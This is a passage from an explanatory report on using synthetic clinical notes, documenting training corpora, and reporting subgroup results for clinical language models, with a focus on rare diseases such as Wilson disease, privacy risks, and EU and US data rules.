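A fact check on a small sample helps explain why. In notes of more than 2,000 words, Llama 3.1 kept 31% of the original facts when it rewrote the whole note at once and 79% when it rewrote it in chunks. But the share of its statements that the original supported fell from 90% to 87% with chunks, because a model given only one chunk sometimes fills in the rest without evidence. Misread context was the most common error. The models also confused blood pressure with breathing rate and invented names and dates to replace those the curators had removed.

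The rewritten notes were still useful when added to the real ones. The researchers had Mistral, another of the models, rewrite notes in chunks, then added them to the training set for ICD coding and tested on real notes. For 391 codes that each appeared only ten times in the whole dataset, micro-F1 rose from 0.036 to 0.104, a large relative gain, but the new score is still far too low for practical use. The study didn't test adding repeated copies of the real notes, so some of the gain might have come from repetition.

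### Writing new notes from codes

Developers can also start from a list of diagnoses and have a model write a note about an invented patient. Vo, Wu and Ding (2025), in *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes*, generated about 90,000 discharge summaries covering some 7,900 codes. A code with *n* real examples got

min(25/log(*n* + 5), 50)

synthetic notes, and a code with none got 50. With natural logarithms, a code with one real example would get about 14 notes and a code with nine would get about nine.

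Real patients usually have several diagnoses, so each note needed a realistic combination. For a code with one to nine examples, the researchers copied the full list of diagnoses from a real patient who had it. For a code with none, they took a patient with a related code and swapped in the missing one. Like other ways of borrowing from a related condition, this can introduce errors. In the American ICD-10, the code next to Wilson disease includes Menkes disease, in which the body has too little usable copper instead of too much. Menkes disease usually appears in infancy, so a swap could produce a note about a baby with Wilson disease and seizures.

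Further training on the synthetic notes slightly raised two coding models' macro-F1, which weights every code equally, from 10.4 to 11.1 out of 100 for one and from 12.3 to 13.2 for the other. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not justify the computing power required, and suggest that the synthetic notes were less complex than real ones. They also describe a 2024 study by Falis and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 wrote summaries from code descriptions alone. Clinicians found the main concepts accurate but said the stories lacked variety and context.

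Generating synthetic notes also requires deciding how common each condition should be. *SynGP500* (2025), a set of synthetic notes from Australian general practice, takes its range of conditions from the curriculum for trainee doctors and their frequencies from epidemiological data. This keeps rare conditions from being overrepresented, but it also limits how many examples of them a model can learn from. No one has yet tested whether the notes improve performance on rare conditions.

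### A good score on the wrong test

A synthetic corpus can look much more useful than it is if the test notes are synthetic too. In *Enhancing and Not Replacing Clinical Expertise*, Ioanovici, Feier and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to find terms such as the size and location of a polyp in Romanian colonoscopy reports. One was trained on 100 real reports, one on 100 reports written by GPT-4o, and one on an equal mix. The test set had 20 real reports and 20 synthetic ones.

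| Training reports | F1 on real reports | F1 on synthetic reports | F1 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.898 | 0.469 | 0.698 |
| Synthetic | 0.333 | 0.992 | 0.640 |
| Mixed | 0.895 | 0.992 | 0.943 |

Hospitals need a model that reads real reports, and on those the mixed model did no better overall than the one trained only on real reports. The mixed model was much better at finding locations (0.92 against 0.68) but slightly worse at finding diagnoses, interventions and descriptions of a polyp's shape. The smaller differences could be chance, because there were only 20 real test reports. The paper nevertheless concludes that mixed training works best, based on the last column.

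The model trained only on synthetic reports did badly on real ones, even though two gastroenterologists had helped write the prompts and reviewed a sample of the output. Ioanovici and colleagues treat the high agreement between these reviewers as evidence that the synthetic reports closely resembled real ones. Agreement shows only that the reviewers gave similar ratings, not that the ratings were high. Ioanovici and colleagues also noticed that the synthetic reports had more standardised phrasing, simpler sentences and fewer kinds of abbreviation.

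### Can a generator describe a disease it never learned?

The main objection to synthetic notes is that a language model can't supply facts it doesn't have. If its training data contained almost nothing about a disease, its notes about that disease will be vague or wrong, and a model trained on them will learn the mistakes. This objection is strong when developers give the generator only a disease's name or code, but weaker when they also give it facts about the disease.

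The researchers behind *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* did this for RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model. They took each disease's findings from Orphanet, which records how often patients have each one, and built 30 invented patients per disease:

1. Choose up to three of the disease's frequent findings as the core of the case.
2. Add other findings at random, with common ones more likely to appear.
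3. Replace a few findings with vaguer terms, as a doctor might before knowing the diagnosis.
4. Swap in a few misleading findings from similar diseases.
5. Drop some findings from long lists, because real records are incomplete.
6. Have GPT-4o write the case without telling it the disease, then reveal the name and let it correct mistakes.

Hiding the disease's name at first makes stereotyped cases less likely. If the prompt named Wilson disease, GPT-4o might give every patient Kayser–Fleischer rings, a tremor and liver failure. A model trained on such cases could miss the disease in Dana when she had only the tremor.

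To measure the effect of these cases, the researchers trained a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model on real case reports, synthetic cases, or both, and tested it on published case reports. They counted an answer as correct if the disease was among the model's first five suggestions. The model scored 37.6% when trained only on real case reports and 39.1% when trained only on synthetic cases. Adding synthetic cases to the real ones raised accuracy by 7.3 points on diseases with no real training cases. The generator therefore doesn't need to have learned much about a disease if a curated profile contains the main facts.

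The comparison between real and synthetic cases is uneven, partly because RaDaR's full training set had about twice as many synthetic cases (104,666) as real ones (49,170). The test set included at most three cases of each disease, so it resembled the synthetic set, which had the same number of patients for every disease. In a real clinic, a few rare diseases account for many of the patients, and training on equal numbers could teach a model the wrong base rates. Accuracy also rose on diseases that had no profile and therefore no synthetic cases, so the profiles don't account for all of the improvement. The model may have learned a general way of reasoning from the worked explanations that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for each training case.

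Accuracy rose as the researchers increased the number of invented patients per disease from one to 30, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling raised accuracy by about 6% of its previous value on the published cases and 4% on hospital records.

The objection still holds where no curated knowledge exists. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases were left out of RaDaR's training set because they had no usable profile. Among diseases affecting fewer than one person in a million, real case reports covered 3.5% and synthetic cases raised this to 32.8%, so about two thirds were still missing. Where a profile exists, a system could look it up during diagnosis instead of learning it in training.

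### What a profile leaves out

A list of findings leaves out much of what doctors use, including scans and the response to treatment. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, measured the effect on their rare-disease model, RareSeek-R1. Its first answer was correct for 68.4% of patients when it read their full hospital records, but for 19.2% when it read only a list of findings that software had extracted. Some of that drop comes from extraction mistakes, but synthetic cases built from lists of findings still probably can't teach a model to use everything in a real record.

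RareSeek-R1's training corpus combined 34,666 synthetic cases with 48,852 real records, textbooks, guidelines and published case reports. Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of the whole corpus but not of the synthetic cases alone.

RaDaR's results on real patients are encouraging. It listed the correct disease among its first five answers for 66.9% of patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, compared with 61.8% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In a randomised trial, 76 doctors each diagnosed five real cases from that hospital. Doctors with both RaDaR and the internet were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those with only the internet. But when doctors with RaDaR were wrong, they reported high confidence in 65.9% of those cases, compared with 27.1% for the other group. A test on synthetic cases alone could not have revealed this risk. Both the hospital and trial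 results are for the full model, which also trained on real cases, so they don't show how much the synthetic ones contributed.

### Fictional patients by real doctors

Specialists can write the cases. Pratesi, Farre-Maduell and colleagues (2026) released CliTe in *Multilingual Artificial Datasets for AI-Driven Cardiology*. It is a corpus of 699 reports that cardiologists at hospitals in seven European countries wrote about fictional patients. Each cardiologist wrote in the local language and imitated local writing habits, including abbreviations and typing errors. Professional translators translated 94 of the reports into the other six languages, and a language model translated the rest.

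These reports avoid the problem of a generator that lacks medical knowledge, but they do little for rare diseases. Ischaemic heart disease was the main diagnosis in 199 reports and heart failure in 188, while less frequent conditions such as myocarditis fall into an "other" category. The authors made the numbers of men and women nearly equal, which is useful for fairness but doesn't reflect who gets each disease. In their translation tests, further training on the corpus helped every model they compared, but they say that nobody should use it to build models that predict outcomes for real patients. Writing by hand is also slow, and the corpus has about 430,000 words, compared with 9.1 billion in the rewritten MIMIC notes.

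### Synthetic notes can still expose patients

Researchers often promote synthetic notes as a way to share clinical text without exposing patients. This works best when the process uses no real patient's notes. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes 70 invented patients with 20 to 50 notes each, written from scratch. But a rewritten note still describes a real patient, and Liu and colleagues say that their method gives up privacy protection.

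A generator trained on real notes can also repeat parts of them. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), researchers planted five invented sets of personal details in the training notes, repeating each 100 times. Three reappeared in the synthetic notes when the generator had no special protection. Attackers may also work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found a small but measurable leak of this kind in one clinical model.

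Oversampling increases the privacy risk for the patients it is meant to help. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* cites research in which models reproduced more of their training text when it contained duplicates. If a developer copies Dana's note 99 times, a model is more likely to memorise it, and her rare diagnosis makes her easier to identify.

The usual way to protect patient privacy is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single patient's data can change the model much. But if only one patient in a corpus has a disease, that patient's data is the corpus's only information about it, so stronger protection reduces what the model can learn about the disease.

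## How should a corpus be described and checked before a model is trained on it?

Developers need a written description of the corpus. For example, they need to know how many notes cover Wilson disease before they can give those notes extra weight, and which notes are synthetic so they can keep them out of a test. The people who assembled the corpus have to write most of the description, because they know things that can't be learned from the text, such as which clinics they left out and why a field is often blank.

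### What belongs in the description

The table describes an invented corpus of 1,000 neurology notes from each of Dana Marsh's two possible hospitals.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Sites and dates | Northside and Southside, 2019–2025; Southside changed its record system in March 2022 |
| Exclusions | Patients under 18; notes shorter than 100 words |
| Counts by condition | Wilson disease: 100 notes on 12 patients at Northside, 5 notes on 4 patients at Southside |
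| Counts by group | Age, sex and race at each hospital, with the share unknown |
| Missing data | Only 8% of patients with a tremor have a ceruloplasmin result, because doctors ordered the test only when they suspected Wilson disease |
| Coding rules | American ICD-10; coders treat "likely" as confirmed for inpatients but not for outpatients |
| Processing | Blanks in place of names; original units kept (mg/dL at Northside, g/L at Southside) |
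| Known gaps | Care at other hospitals; Southside's problem lists |

Several of these entries would change what a developer does. The hundred notes on Wilson disease describe only 12 patients, so they contain less data than the note count suggests. Southside's four patients are too few to test a model on. A developer who reads the entry on units would know to convert the copper results before training, and the gap in Southside's problem lists explains why some diagnoses are missing from its notes. The processing entry could also include the ratios Lazem and Teahan proposed for unique and copied text.

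The share of unknown values matters because it limits how precisely the other figures describe the corpus. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used chest X-rays of 60,547 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The researchers found a record of race or ethnicity for 47,855 (79.0%), and 17.1% of those were Black. If none of the other 12,692 patients were Black, the share among all patients would be 13.5%, and if all of them were, it would be 34.5%. Neither extreme is likely, but the researchers warn that the patients without a record may differ from the rest. Their other dataset, from Indiana, has no public breakdown by age, sex or race.

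### Three guides to writing one

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes questions that the creators of any dataset should answer. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a datasheet listing its properties and limits.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, which build on datasheets but focus on bias in health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who create datasets and 11 are for people who use them.

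TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting guideline for studies of language models in medicine. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study.

| | Datasheets | STANDING Together | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | Creators of any dataset | Creators and users of health datasets | Researchers publishing a study |
| Form | Questions | Recommendations to answer in prose | Checklist |
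| What it asks about the data | Purpose, funding, contents, collection, cleaning, suitable uses, distribution and upkeep | Origin, sampling, changes over time, groups present and absent, missing data, labels and exclusions | Sources for training and testing, distribution, oldest and newest text, processing, missing and imbalanced data |

STANDING Together gives the fullest guidance on who is missing from a dataset. It asks dataset creators to report how many values are "unknown" or "other", whether some groups have more missing data than others, and why. It asks dataset users to decide in advance which groups a product might fail, report its performance for each with a measure of uncertainty, and then look for problems in other groups. Alderman and colleagues consider the guidance relevant to large general models, though they didn't write it specifically for them.

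The dates on the TRIPOD-LLM checklist are especially useful for language models. If the newest text in a training corpus is from June 2025, the corpus can't include a case report first published in 2026. But researchers usually fill in the checklist when they publish, which is too late to change the corpus.

None of the three specifically calls for reporting the number of patients with each disease. STANDING Together comes closest because it allows groups to be defined by diagnosis, but most of its examples are demographic. A hospital could follow all three in good faith and still not reveal that it had only four patients with Wilson disease.

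### How often do developers report these figures?

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed commercial AI products for radiology in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. They found 545 studies that tested 252 products on patients. Only 392 of the studies (72%) gave patient numbers by sex, age or race, and 77 (14%) gave both these numbers and the product's performance for each group. Osaka Metropolitan University's September 2026 announcement of the review, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, can be read as saying that all 545 studies reported demographic data.

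| | Studies that gave patient numbers | Of these, studies that also gave results |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age group | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the prostate, where a comparison would make no sense.

Newer studies were slightly more likely to give patient numbers (the odds rose by 6.5% per year of publication), but not clearly more likely to give results by group. Studies funded by the manufacturer were no better or worse than others. One researcher designed and carried out the review, which could have affected which studies it included.

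Other reviews of medical imaging found similar gaps. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that organisers reported patients' sex for 29.9% of 458 tasks in AI competitions. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* looked at products approved in Japan and found none with results by age, sex or ethnicity, and none whose package insert gave results by hospital.

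These reviews cover products that read images, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* provides more direct evidence. It applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of language models in kidney medicine and found that information about the datasets was often incomplete.

### How 94% can hide a failure

Suppose a model is right in 95% of common cases and 10% of rare ones, and rare cases make up 1% of the total. Its pooled accuracy is

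0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 10% = 94.15%

If rare diseases make up 1% of cases, a model that gets 95% of the other cases right would have a pooled accuracy of 94.05% with every rare case wrong and 95.05% with every one right. Because these figures differ by only one percentage point, a reader who sees only the pooled figure can't tell how well the model does on rare diseases.

Walston and colleagues give a formula for the worst result that a pooled score can hide. If the pooled score is *S* and a group makes up a share *x* of the cases, the group's score could be as low as

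1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. One chest X-ray product averaged 84% sensitivity, meaning that it found 84% of true cases. Women made up 47% of the patients, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%, assuming they made up the same share of the true cases. For any group smaller than 16%, it could be zero. In the rare-disease example, the pooled error rate is 5.85%, so the model could fail completely on any group smaller than that.

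This is a limit rather than an estimate, and real products probably seldom come near it. The only way to find out how close they come is to publish the results for each group.

Separate results are useful only if each is based on enough cases. A test of 3,000 cases would include about 30 rare ones. If the model gets three of those right, its measured accuracy is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. That is enough to rule out good performance on rare cases, but not to distinguish a model that is nearly useless on them from one that is right a quarter of the time.

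Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 140 rare cases, or 14,000 cases in all. A random sample of the population would have to include about 4 million people to contain that many cases of a disease as rare as Wilson disease. Developers therefore need to seek out rare cases through registries or specialist clinics, and they can check whether they have too few by counting them before training.

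Datasets often have too few patients for even common comparisons. Walston and colleagues estimated how many people a study would need to compare a tuberculosis product's sensitivity in men and women. They found it would need 2,798 people if 10% of those tested had tuberculosis, but one study with that rate had 1,232. They judged 14 of 21 datasets too small, though they present the calculation as an illustration.

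Results also have to be split by hospital. The next table divides 10,000 invented cases between the hospital that supplied the training data and one that supplied none.

| | Common cases | Rare cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 7,705 of 7,900 (97.5%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 96.7% |
| Held-out hospital | 1,700 of 2,000 (85.0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 84.2% |
| Both | 95.0% | 10.0% | 94.15% |

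The pooled accuracy is 94.15%, but a new hospital should expect closer to 84%. Splitting the results only by condition would hide the drop between hospitals from 97.5% to 85.0% on common cases, and the failure on rare cases would be hidden if the results were split only by hospital. The table doesn't establish that the model is worse at rare cases in the held-out hospital than in the training hospital. It got none of the 20 rare cases right in the held-out hospital, but the interval for that result runs from 0% to 17%, which includes the training hospital's 12.5%.

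### Checks on the data itself

Some problems are visible before anyone trains a model. A chart of ceruloplasmin results by hospital would show that hospitals reported them in different units, even if the corpus description didn't mention it.

Shortcuts are harder to see. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported in August 2026 that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration had developed a tool to look for them, called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing). Utility is how much an attribute, such as the hospital or the patient's sex, helps to predict the label. Detectability is how easily a model could recognise that attribute from the image or text. An attribute that scores high on both could become a shortcut. The heading "HPI" in the Northside notes would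 score high on both.

In a set of health record texts, G-AUDIT found that clinical specialty carried the highest risk of bias, above patients' sex or race for several tasks. This is consistent with the epilepsy models at Penn, which lost more accuracy between specialties than between states on one task, and it suggests that describing a corpus only by sex, age and race would leave out an important source of error. A high G-AUDIT score is only a warning, because a model may not use an available shortcut. The tool can only assess attributes that someone has recorded, so it couldn't have produced this result on a corpus without specialty labels.

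Developers also need to keep test cases out of the training data. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that when a model is pretrained on vast amounts of open data, the test data may not be independent. Anyone who holds the corpus can search it for the test cases before training. People using another company's model usually can't do this, so they have to rely on cases that date from after the training data was collected or that were never public.

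### Does a good description predict a model's bias?

Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, described a corpus in detail and then tested models trained on it. Their corpus, HC4, has 89 billion tokens of medical and scientific literature and no patient records. They kept only English texts with licences that allow commercial use. They list the number of documents and tokens from each of 15 sources, and the number of duplicates removed. These counts show, for example, that clinical guidelines make up about 0.03 billion tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the corpus. The composition table doesn't break the text down by disease or patient group.

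The researchers trained nine small models from scratch on equal amounts of text, one for each combination of three designs (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and three corpora (HC4 and two collections of web text, SlimPajama and FineWeb). They then took exam cases about patients in pain, had GPT-4o write versions that named the patient's ethnicity, gender or age group, and measured how the added words changed the probability each model gave to each pain drug. A model's score for a group is the number of drugs that became significantly more likely when the group was named, minus the number that became significantly less likely.

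| Patient described as | Models trained on HC4 | Models trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | Tended to favour pain drugs | Tended to disfavour them, especially non-opioids |
| Asian | Tended to favour pain drugs | Tended to disfavour opioids |
| Elderly | Disfavoured opioids | Tended to favour pain drugs |

The corpus clearly affected the results, but so did the model's design. Llama 3 and Mistral models trained on HC4 favoured opioids for women, while the GPT-2 model trained on the same text disfavoured them. Developers couldn't have predicted either result from even a thorough description of HC4, so they have to test the model as well as document the text.

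Maslenkova and colleagues call a positive score "overprescription", but they compared each patient with an otherwise identical one whose group the case didn't mention, not with the correct treatment. The score also counts drugs and ignores the size of each change. They used only one model for each combination, so some differences could come from randomness in training. The models had only 124 to 179 million parameters, and the researchers suspect that larger ones might be less sensitive to a patient's group.

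### Which rules bind developers?

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Developers must document where the data came from, how they prepared and labelled it, what they assumed it measures, and which gaps could prevent compliance. They must look for biases that could harm people and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. It must also reflect where people will use the system, so a developer selling to hospitals in Lisbon would have to consider whether notes from Boston are suitable.

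The Act's original timetable applies these rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 and to some other high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 August 2028 and 2 December 2027, respectively. In December 2025, it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules, including Article 10, don't apply directly. As of December 2026, Article 10 doesn't bind the makers of AI medical devices under either timetable. The European Health Data Space will separately require public descriptions of the datasets it makes available.

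In the United States, the January 2024 rule known as HTI-1, which updated the list of data for certified record software, also covers predictive tools. Since 1 January 2025, companies that supply such tools as part of software certified for decision support have had to give users 31 "source attributes". These include the tool's purpose, the criteria for including patients in the training data, how representative those patients are, how well the data matches the intended setting, and the results of any external validation. If there was no external validation, the software can mark that information as unavailable.

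HTI-1 doesn't require a count of patients by disease, and it doesn't cover a model that a hospital builds for itself. In December 2025, the US health department proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attributes as part of a wider cut in certification requirements. Whether companies must still give hospitals this information depends on the final version of that rule.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

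Writing a good description takes time, and Alderman and colleagues accept that small teams may struggle to find it. They want research funders to pay for the work. They also allow the description of a new dataset to refer to the existing description of its source, which could save a lot of effort because so many teams use MIMIC. Software can produce most of the counts, but someone who knows the hospital still has to explain why a test is missing or what a local code means.

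Privacy is a more serious objection for rare diseases. If Southside reports four patients with Wilson disease and breaks them down by age and sex, neighbours might recognise Dana. Information about religion or sexual orientation can put people in danger in some countries. Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing totals instead of individual details where there is a risk. Southside could report "fewer than ten", and a developer would still know that the hospital has too few patients for a test. Southside would also have to withhold the combined total for both hospitals, because a reader could subtract Northside's 12 to find Southside's number.

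Developers who leave out all sensitive information can't check, for example, whether a model works equally well for patients of different races. Article 10 therefore makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias if other data wouldn't be enough.

Companies also worry that a description would tell competitors which hospitals supply their data and how they clean it. Alderman and colleagues reply that a summary is useful even if the data stays private, and that a company that withholds something should say so and explain why. Disclosure can also be limited to certain readers. HTI-1 requires companies to show source attributes to the software's users, not to the public, and the AI Act lets regulators inspect technical documents under a duty of confidentiality. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs to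 know how many patients with each disease were in the training and test data, and a company can usually provide those numbers without revealing where the data came from.
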